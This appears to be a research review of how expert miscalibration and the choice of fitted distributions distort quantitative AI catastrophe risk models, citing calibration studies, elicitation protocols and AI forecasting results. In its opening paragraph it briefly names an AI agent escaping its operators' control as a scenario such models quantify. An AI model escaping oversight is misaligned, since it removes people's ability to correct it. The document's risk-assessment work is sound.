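# How miscalibrated judgments propagate through quantitative AI catastrophe risk models

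## Risk models built on expert judgment, and what miscalibration means

A quantitative AI risk model is a calculation that turns a scenario in which an AI system contributes to serious harm into a number, such as a probability or an amount of damage per year. For example, criminals could use a chatbot to write better malware, or an AI agent could escape its operators' control. Regulators and AI companies want these numbers to help decide whether a system is safe enough to release. Most of the inputs are people's judgments, because the disasters have not happened, and people tend to be overconfident when they give numerical judgments. Their overconfidence carries through the calculation into the final number and affects any decision based on it.

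### The form of a risk model

Most work in the field goes back to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answer is a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly, into building the scenario and then estimating its likelihood and harm.

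The method as a whole is called probabilistic risk assessment, and engineers developed it largely for nuclear power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as its first large-scale use. That study relied on two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the disaster and traces back the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from the first mishap and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it holds or fails.

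For AI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compute risk as a product of three terms: how often someone or something sets off the chain of events, how likely the whole chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. Where the danger is deliberate misuse, they split the first term into the number of actors and the number of attempts each actor makes in a year, since AI might draw in new attackers and might also speed up the old ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use nearly the same form. For each route of attack,

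expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success,

and they then subtract the harm that the same route would have caused without AI.

Modellers usually calculate the probability of success from a small tree of steps. When an attacker needs every step to work, they multiply the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. When any one of several steps is enough, they multiply the probabilities of failure and subtract the result from one. Suppose a phishing email gets an attacker into a network 30% of the time and a software flaw does so 20% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the attacker must then run malicious code on the victim's machines, and succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 22% of the time.

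Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the modeller gives each one a distribution of possible values instead of a single figure. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of damage.

### Why judgment fills most of the inputs

Jackson and colleagues sort the evidence for these models into experiments, historical records and expert judgment. The experiments are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems. A benchmark can show that a system can write working malware, but it gives little idea of how many criminals will use the system for this or how often the malware will get past a real company's defences. Historical records are patchy even for ordinary cybercrime, where estimates of the damage differ between sources and records rarely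 note whether the attacker used AI. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the events AI catastrophe models describe have not occurred, and that the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented.

So modellers ask experts, using a structured procedure called elicitation. Murray and colleagues asked each expert for four things about each input: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert was that the true value lay between the two ends. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. In a larger elicitation, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated probability distributions for the severity of harm from AI over five years. Because human experts are scarce, some modellers also use language models as stand-ins. Murray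 and colleagues had one play five cybersecurity specialists and told it in the instructions that it had been overconfident in the past.

In other cases, the modellers supply the judgments themselves. Anterola and colleagues base their total for cybercrime damage on an outside estimate, but they describe their success probabilities and attack volumes as their own priors, chosen for illustration.

Kaplan and Garrick defended using numbers based on expert judgment in calculations. They called probability "the science of handling the lack of data", and thought that people with too little data had nothing else to use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. Where historical data are sparse or absent, it recommends that assessors choose among broad probability bands, each covering perhaps a factor of ten, instead of giving precise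 probabilities. That seems sensible, though assessors can still be overconfident about which band they pick.

One input in Murray and colleagues' work is the chance that a ransomware attacker manages to run code on a small business's systems. They put it at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, and warned that their source material was weak. To check their review process, they showed an outside expert a deliberately inflated version of the figures. He thought it too high and suggested 60%, with a range from 40% to 80%. His middle figure is close to their original 50%, but his range is little more than half as wide. The comparison is rough because he seems to have read the top figure as a 90th percentile, not a 95th. The exercise could not show which width is right.

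### Percentiles, ranges and two kinds of uncertainty

A percentile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. The 50th percentile is the median, and a 90% range normally runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, whose outside estimate Anterola and colleagues cite, put global cybercrime damage at about $500bn a year, with a 90% range from $100bn to $1tn. Read literally, this range means there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below $100bn and a 5% chance that it is above $1tn.

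Percentiles can also describe the spread of best guesses across a group, which is easy to confuse with one person's uncertainty. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers on the probability of an existential catastrophe. The researchers' median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Any one researcher may have been less uncertain than that range suggests. The middle 90% of the language models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' answers are much closer together, but this is not evidence that they are more accurate.

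A range can express epistemic uncertainty or chance (aleatory) variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence would shrink it. Chance variation is the difference between one event and the next, and it would remain even if everyone knew all the rates exactly. Kaplan and Garrick explain the difference with a coin. Someone who has never tested the coin may be unsure what share of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, and tossing it will reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Someone who knows the share exactly still cannot say how the next toss will land, because of chance variation.

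Murray and colleagues ask experts only for their epistemic uncertainty. An expert's range for the damage from an attack is a range for the *average* damage, and it leaves out how much the damage varies between victims. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the total risk when a few events cause most of the harm, and they advise modelling the extremes separately. A model can therefore understate extreme outcomes even when its experts judge their own uncertainty perfectly, and overconfident experts make the problem worse.

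### Calibration, and the two ways to miss

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches how often the expert is right. For ranges, the simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of an expert's ranges that contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges have a hit rate of about 90%. One miss doesn't prove that an expert is miscalibrated, since about one range in ten should miss. Calibration can be measured only over many questions with known answers, which a catastrophe model lacks.

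Overprecision means giving ranges too narrow for the confidence attached to them. It is distinct from other kinds of overconfidence, such as believing oneself better than other people. Moore and Healy describe the usual test, in which researchers ask people for 90% ranges around numerical facts, such as the length of the Nile, and count how many contain the true value. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues suggest that one reason for overprecision is that people know their knowledge is incomplete but do not know how to reflect that in the distribution they write down.

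A location error, by contrast, is a best guess that is too high or too low. In a hypothetical case that shows the difference, an analyst knows the true costs of twenty past cyberattacks and asks two experts for a best guess and a 90% range for each attack's cost.

- The first expert guesses too high ten times and too low ten times, so her guesses have no lean. But her ranges run only from two thirds of her guess to one and a half times it, and ten of the twenty true costs fall outside. Her ranges are centred correctly on the whole and much too narrow.
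- The second expert's guesses all come out at roughly a third of the true cost. His ranges, however, run from a tenth of his guess to ten times it, and all twenty contain the truth. His ranges are wide enough (wider than they need to be, in fact) and centred in the wrong place.

Judged by hit rate alone, the first expert would look miscalibrated and the second would not. The hit rate may also not show which fault is present. If the second expert had given ranges from a third of his guess to three times it, about half the true costs would have fallen just above the upper end, and he would have scored about the same 50% as the first expert. The direction of the misses would still distinguish them, because hers fall on both sides of her ranges and his all fall above. Widening her ranges would correct them, while his need to move upwards.

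Experts can be more accurate than novices without being better calibrated. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked information technology professionals and university students to give ranges for quantities related to the technology industry and the students' own university. When people answered questions about their own field or university, the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, but the ranges were also narrower. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so the ranges contained the true value no more often.

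### The tail, and an invented example

Catastrophe risk analysis is mainly concerned with the tail of a distribution, where the unlikely and very harmful outcomes lie. An average hides the tail. For example, a certain loss of $10m and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10bn have the same expected loss, though few people would treat them alike. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence. They preferred a curve showing the probability of suffering at least each amount of damage. A point on this curve is approximately an exceedance probability, which is the probability that harm is greater than a stated amount.

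Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risks as those that could materially contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

The example that follows is invented, and its numbers describe no real threat. It concerns one kind of AI-aided attack, with four inputs multiplied together:

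annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

| Input (invented) | Median | Stated 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 33 to 300 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 3.3 to 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.001 | 0.00033 to 0.003 |
| Damage per success | $10m | $3.3m to $30m |

Each range runs from one third of the median to three times the median. At the medians, 100 actors make a total of 1,000 attempts a year, one attempt succeeds, and the damage is $10m. That $10m is also the median annual damage if the inputs are independent and each is spread evenly around its median in ratio terms, so that the true value is as likely to be below half the median as above double it. The ranges are epistemic, as in Murray and colleagues' models, so "annual damage" means the average over many such years. With an average of one success a year, more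 than a third of years would have no successes.

The example estimates the chance that annual damage exceeds $1bn, a hundred times the median. (The $1bn figure comes from SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident rather than annual damage.) If all four inputs were at the top of their ranges, the damage would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the median, or $810m. Damage can therefore exceed $1bn only if at least one input is above the expert's range for it.

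## How often experts' ranges miss the true value

If the experts in the invented example were perfectly calibrated, each true value would have a 5% chance of lying above the top of its range. Psychologists have tested people's calibration many times, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that 90% ranges usually contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. People who should miss one time in ten therefore miss about half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve and the ranges sit in the right place on average, someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth half the time needs to make them about 2.4 times as wide.

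### Whether expertise helps

Most of these experiments tested undergraduates on trivia, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant, so they leave open whether professionals do better in their own fields. McKenzie and colleagues gave 43 IT professionals and 92 students the same 40 questions, half about the IT industry and half about the students' university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The researchers told everyone to expect about four misses in 40, but people missed about 24 on average.

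When the answers were percentages, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. When the answers were quantities, such as the number of undergraduates, the experts' ranges contained the true value 43% of the time and the novices' 36%, because the experts' midpoints were closer to the truth and their ranges were no narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled with the size of the industry figures, which averaged more than 27 billion, and that experts and novices normally have equal hit rates.

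They then asked 136 other students to guess how the experts and novices had done on the percentage questions. These students expected about 75% of the experts' 90% ranges to contain the true value, but only 44% did. They guessed 48% for novices, which was much closer to the novices' actual result. So someone reading a risk model may know that experts are overconfident and still trust their ranges far too much.

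Studies of other professions mostly agree. McKenzie and colleagues describe work by Russo and Schoemaker, who asked people in advertising, oil and money management for 90% and 95% ranges in their own fields and typically found hit rates of 40% to 60%. Önkal and colleagues found hit rates of 40% to 56% for 90% ranges on exchange rates a day or a week ahead. The experts' best guesses tended to be more accurate than the novices', but their hit rates were not higher. Auditors did much better in a study by Tomassini and colleagues, where their 98% ranges contained 93% of the account balances. The researchers had trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, so expertise may not explain the result. Even these auditors' ranges missed 7% of the time instead of 2%, which is a big difference when estimating tail risks.

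*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the largest collection of professional judgments, drawn from 45 expert panels that organisations commissioned for real problems, from nuclear accidents to volcanoes and banking. The 521 experts gave about 67,000 judgments, usually a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. Nearly all the panels included seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, so Cooke and Goossens could compare the experts' percentiles with the truth. They measure calibration with a statistical score instead of a hit rate.

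Experts on these panels differ widely, so an average hit rate of about 50% is a poor guide to any particular expert's hit rate. Cooke and Goossens write that the organisation paying for a study often has to decide whether an expert whose answers were badly wrong and very overconfident should count as much as one whose answers were precise and accurate.

Performance on almanac questions, which cover general facts found in reference books, reportedly does not predict performance in an expert's own field. The trivia experiments are therefore weaker evidence about professionals. Similarly, a cybersecurity specialist who does well on a general-knowledge calibration quiz has not shown that her ranges for attack success rates are wide enough.

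### How the question changes the answer

Some of the overprecision depends on how researchers ask for the range. In one experiment reviewed in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020), Budescu and Du found that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. A group of auditors showed a similar pattern, with underconfidence at 50% and 80% and overconfidence only at 98%.

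A 70% range normally leaves a 15% chance that the true value lies above it, and gives no information about how far above. An analyst who asks experts for 70% ranges but wants the 95th percentile still has to estimate it some other way, and experts' own judgment seems to be least accurate at those extremes.

Asking for each end of the range separately also reduces overconfidence. Soll and Klayman asked some people for a single 80% range, and others for a value that the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and a value that it had a 90% chance of falling below. Both versions ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles, but people were less overconfident when they answered in two steps. Soll and Klayman suggest that people think of different evidence for each end. Teigen and Jørgensen asked one group only for the lower end and another only for the upper end. The gap between the two groups' answers was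 wider than the ranges of people who gave both ends.

Teigen and Jørgensen also found less overprecision when people chose a range first and then said how confident they were in it. Murray and colleagues used this approach in their AI risk models. Supporters of the method think it also matters when experts give their best guess, because those who give it first may stay too close to it when choosing the ends of the range. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with 550 people, who estimated percentages such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Giving the best guess first or last made no difference to calibration, and it made no significant difference to accuracy in eight of nine tests. The participants were members of the public, not specialists, but the order is probably not worth much of an analyst's attention.

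### Forecasters who are nearly calibrated

Some people do much better than the laboratory results suggest. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over three years, the forecasters gave probabilities for events such as the United Nations recognising a Palestinian state by a certain date. On average they gave a probability of 65.4% to the outcome they thought most likely, which occurred 63.3% of the time.

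Training and teamwork reduced even this small error. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for people who worked in teams after an hour of online training in probability.

The tournament made good calibration easier than most expert elicitation does. Participants assigned probabilities to a short list of outcomes instead of setting the ends of a range. They could revise their forecasts whenever news came in, and they saw their scores on a leaderboard. Moore and colleagues contrast them with political experts Tetlock had studied earlier, who had no such feedback and were persistently overconfident. Subject knowledge does not seem to explain the participants' good results, because those who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably better calibrated on it.

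The tournament provides little evidence of how well these forecasters would predict the rare disasters in catastrophe models, because its organisers deliberately avoided events that they thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. The forecasters also did worst when they gave extreme probabilities. Outcomes they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time, so they were wrong twice as often as they expected. In the 7.8% of forecasts where they were completely certain, they were right only 84% of the time.

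Testing people directly on rare events takes many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of thirty unrelated events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that result is 74% if 1% is correct and 40% if the true chance is 3%, so it is weak evidence that the forecaster's estimate is not three times too low. Testing the 0.001 chance of success in the invented example would take thousands of questions.

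In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025 and finds almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. An analyst therefore can't use short-term accuracy to choose between people who give high estimates and people who give low ones. Short-term skill may still carry over to forecasts of existential risk, but this can't be checked yet because nobody knows the right answers.

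### What the 2022 tournament got wrong about AI

The tournament also tested judgments about AI. Participants forecast scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). They also forecast when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. One did so in July 2025. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

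| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI improved faster than both groups expected, and the superforecasters were more surprised. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions.

Forecasters can give the true outcome a low probability because their best guess is far off, because their range is too narrow, or through bad luck. Here the results kept landing on the high side, which suggests that misplaced best guesses were a large part of the problem. On climate technology, participants in the same tournament expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual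 figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of expecting too little change would not explain both errors, so participants seem to have misjudged particular trends.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) provides more useful evidence about the width of the ranges. Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created the MATH benchmark, had made his own forecast for 2024 at about the same time as the tournament. His median for MATH was 80.7% and the AI experts' was 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the result would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed theirs. Both figures should be 5%, because a 95th percentile leaves a 5% chance of a higher result. Since the medians nearly match, the difference must come from the experts' thinner upper tail.

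This test is small, and it compares old forecasts with a newer forecast rather than the final result, but it separates the two faults. The superforecasters had wider ranges than the AI experts but still looked worse because their ranges were too low. The Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. In the tournament's opening round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. The language model Minerva reached 50% around the time they answered.

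Forecasts were even less accurate in an earlier contest on the same benchmarks. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected MATH scores to rise from 6.9% in August 2021 to 12.7% in June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, deep in the upper tail of their distribution. The MMLU score was also far into the tail, at about 68% against a forecast of 57.1%.

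Two details make this result less damning for the forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, so some of the narrowness was not their fault. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said a wider limit might have saved his MMLU forecast, but that his MATH forecast would almost certainly have missed anyway. The record MATH score also came out on the day the question closed. Had it come out a day later, the forecast would have looked far better.

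*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from Steinhardt's work that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. That reading is generous because Steinhardt's impression of experts in the first year came from informal conversations, while those in the second year made formal forecasts for a small reward. He suggests that the extra effort and the kind of expert who volunteers may explain the improvement.

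The benchmarks mostly measure the same thing, so misses on them should not be counted as separate failures. A better language model will usually score higher on mathematics problems, exams and reading tests alike. If four results were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a one in 160,000 chance of seeing all four land above her 95th percentiles, so that outcome would be strong evidence that her ranges were wrong. The chance would be one in twenty if all four depended entirely on the general pace of AI progress. The tournament's AI questions are probably much closer to the second case. They are good evidence that participants underestimated language models between 2022 and 2025, but weak evidence about how often their ranges would miss on unrelated subjects.

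### Forecasts scored since then

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a later survey, which allows a more direct count of misses. Hundreds of people, most of them early in AI careers, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and some also gave 80% ranges.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
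| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
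| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Of the 906 valid ranges, about 77% contained the outcome, which is close to the 80% target and far better than the laboratory results. Experiments on question format suggest, however, that an 80% range is an easier test than a 90% range. Giving a range was also optional, and just over a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid one. Most importantly, the 906 ranges covered only seven questions, so they are not independent tests of calibration. For example, all the revenue forecasts were judged against the same surprising figure, $30.4bn, and 42% of the ranges missed it.

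Revenue had the lowest hit rate. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure, which may explain part of the error, but Epoch AI attributes most of it to extraordinary growth. Forecasters were generally better at predicting benchmarks than effects in the wider world. This is a problem for risk models, because inputs such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack resemble revenue more than test scores. Among the benchmarks, forecasters underestimated the cybersecurity result the most.

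The misses in 2025 went in both directions. Forecasters overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified, and so did *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the scenario predicted a best score of 85% by the middle of the year, but the actual figure was 74.5%. People who had learned from earlier surprises to expect fast progress could still set their best guess too high.

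By early 2026, forecasts were probably too low again, at least on one prominent measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the longest software tasks the system can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which a panel forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The medians alone can't show whether individual experts' ranges were wide enough.

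*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) looks back at its author's January forecast of the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026. The author, who works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By February, METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the author's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. Even if the January range turns out to be too low, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should miss a 60% range like this one two times in five.

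## Turning an expert's range into a probability distribution

A Monte Carlo simulation needs a complete probability distribution to draw values from, including the probability of values beyond both ends of the expert's range. Experts seldom provide this, so the analyst chooses a formula to supply it. That choice can remove most of the tail even when the expert's range is as wide as it should be.

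### The four questions

Murray and colleagues took their four questions from the IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) protocol. Each expert gives, in this order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the range contains the true value. Experts answer alone before and after a discussion, and the analyst combines the second set of answers.

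*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) explains that the word "plausible" discourages experts from giving useless limits, such as 0% and 100% for a probability. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is probably outside her own range, which experts rarely believe.

Experts can also choose their own confidence level, and the analyst rescales their ranges afterwards. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested this format in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* and found that 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. This was much better than in earlier studies, but the experts were still overconfident by about 12 points.

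Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question when experts estimate the probability of a single event, because the experts would be rating their confidence in their own degree of belief. Murray and colleagues do ask it about probabilities, but theirs are average success rates over many attempts, which someone could in principle count. A one-off disaster has no such rate, so nobody could check a range for its probability this way.

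### Putting the answers on one scale

One expert may be 60% confident in her range and another 90% confident in his. Hemming and colleagues put such ranges on one scale by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion:

new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the confidence level the analyst wants. Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from an attack is $10m, and she is 50% confident that it is between $6m and $20m. For a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.8 (90/50) and gets $2.8m to $28m. If her lowest value were $4m, the new lower end would be −$0.8m, and the analyst would set it to zero.

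This rule is exact if the expert considers all values equally likely, but it makes ranges too narrow if her uncertainty follows a bell curve. In that case, widening a 50% range to a 90% range requires multiplying its width by about 2.4. If the analyst multiplied by 1.8, a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges would contain the truth only 78% of the time instead of the intended 90%, so the analyst would have made her judgments overprecise.

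Hemming and colleagues use the rule mainly to help experts compare their ranges during the discussion, and they tell experts to change any rescaled range that misrepresents their beliefs. In their experience, fitting a distribution instead makes little difference to the graphs experts see. That is a fair reason to use the rule for a graph, where the tail is barely visible, but not for an input to a catastrophe model. Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to the percentiles that each expert's answers imply.

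Those percentiles still depend on an assumption about how the remaining probability is spread outside the expert's range. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues point out in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that experts do not specify this. If an expert is 90% confident, analysts usually put 5% on each side of the range, but an expert thinking about cyberattacks might put 9% above it and 1% below.

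The confidence figure may also be vague. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow, a journey of 33 minutes in usual traffic. He asked some for a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people think of a value that is very likely to be high enough, whatever percentage the question mentions.

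The percentile that an expert's upper end represents greatly affects the tail of the distribution. In the invented example, damage per success has a median of $10m and an upper end of $30m. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the chance that damage exceeds $50m is 3% if $30m is the expert's 90th percentile, 0.8% if it is her 95th, and 0.03% if it is her 99th.

### The distributions that analysts fit

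A **beta distribution** covers values between 0 and 1, so it suits probabilities. Two numbers, α and β, control its shape. Its height at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). An expert gives three values (a lowest, a highest and a best guess), but only α and β can be adjusted, so the distribution usually can't match all three exactly.

A **PERT distribution** is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak, or mode, at m. Project planners devised it for estimating how long tasks would take. Its defining assumption is that

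mean = (a + 4m + b)/6.

The peak therefore counts four times as much as either end. This weighting determines the whole shape once the analyst has chosen a, m and b.

A **triangular distribution** uses the same three numbers. Its probability curve rises in a straight line from the minimum a to the mode m, then falls in a straight line to the maximum b. Its mean is (a + m + b)/3. With a minimum of $1m, a mode of $10m and a maximum of $50m, the mean is $20.3m for the triangular distribution and $15.2m for the PERT. Switching from the PERT to the triangular distribution without refitting would therefore raise expected damage by about a third.

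A **lognormal distribution** describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It has no maximum, and equal ratios above and below the median are equally likely. The invented range for damage per success runs from a third of the median to three times the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(3)/1.645, or 0.668.

An analyst using any of these must also decide whether an expert's "best guess" is a mean, a median or a mode, which Hemming and colleagues say the IDEA format leaves undefined. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat it as the mode, citing evidence that experts tend to report the value they consider most likely. The choice matters for a lopsided quantity such as damage. A PERT distribution with the bounds given above and a mode of $10m has a median of about $14m.

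### The same range with different tails

The table compares distributions fitted to the invented range for damage per success. In the last row, the logarithm of damage follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, instead of the normal distribution used in a lognormal. Both are bell-shaped, but the t-distribution has fatter tails.

| Distribution | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance above $50m | Chance above $100m |
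|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT ($1m, $10m, $50m) | $3.6m | $30.8m | $15.2m | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal | $3.3m | $30m | $12.5m | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Log Student-t | $3.3m | $30m | infinite | 2.1% | 0.8% |

The expert's range determines the middle of the distribution, but the tail depends on which family the analyst chooses. An expert who saw only the percentiles could reasonably accept any of the three distributions, yet the probability that an attack's average damage exceeds $50m is zero under the PERT and about one in 50 under the log Student-t.

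*On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (Gosling, 2008) shows the same problem with an expert who gives a median of 0 and quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) of −0.6745 and 0.6745. A normal distribution, a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution can all match these figures exactly, but the chance of a value above 4 is about 0.003% for the normal, 0.4% for the t-distribution and 5% for the Cauchy.

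Asking for more percentiles may still leave the shape of the distribution uncertain. Gosling adds the 10th and 90th percentiles, but assumes that the expert may be out by 2.5 percentage points in each probability and by 0.05 in each value. He finds that practically any symmetric distribution with a single peak could still fit. He recommends that analysts test how much their results depend on the tail and show experts what the fitted distribution implies. In the invented example, an analyst could ask the expert, "Under this curve, damage can't exceed $50m. Do you agree?" Her answer would be unreliable, since people judge extremes badly, but it would reflect her own judgment rather than just the choice of curve.

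### The case for distributions with a maximum

Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for other quantities. They argue that these bounded distributions exclude impossible values, can be strongly skewed in either direction, and keep the model simple because every input uses a related curve. They list the lognormal as a possible extension and say they left it out only for simplicity.

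There is a strong argument against fitting a lognormal to a probability, because a lognormal has no upper limit. For example, one fitted to Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimate, with a median of 50% and a 95th percentile of 90%, would give a 2.6% chance that the success rate is above 100%.

Damage has no such natural ceiling. Murray and colleagues adjust a and b until the curve matches the expert's percentiles, which puts the maximum well above her range. This avoids the crudest mistake, treating her highest plausible value as the maximum. But the maximum is still a by-product of the fit. In the invented example, the expert left a 5% chance of average damage above $30m, and the PERT puts all of it between $30m and $50m, although nobody judged that damage above $50m was impossible.

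Older criticism of PERT also concerns the middle of the distribution. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT and Decision Analysis* repeats the complaint that nobody has a prior reason to expect a person's beliefs to follow a beta distribution. The formula for the mean therefore relies on an assumption about the expert's beliefs that she has not stated.

Whether the PERT makes a risk look larger or smaller than the lognormal does depends on which measure a company uses. The PERT's mean in the table, which is the expected damage, is about a fifth higher, but its chance of exceeding $50m is lower.

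Choosing the heaviest tail available is not a safe default either. The log Student-t has an infinite mean, so an analyst would have to truncate it to calculate an expected loss, which again requires judging how bad the worst case could be. For damage, the lognormal seems a better starting point than the PERT, provided the analyst also tries a heavier tail and reports how much the answer changes.

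### An average is not an event

The tail discussed so far consists of possible values for *average* damage, the only quantity Murray and colleagues ask about. Even a well-fitted distribution of the average does not describe how much damage one attack might cause.

Suppose an expert knows that successful attacks cost exactly $10m on average, so her range for the average has no width, and that the cost of individual attacks follows a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 2. Half of the attacks then cost less than $1.4m, while 1.6% cost more than $100m and account for 44% of all damage. About one attack in 2,100 costs more than $1bn. Even though the expert's average is correct, a model that used only that average would put the chance of a $1bn attack at zero.

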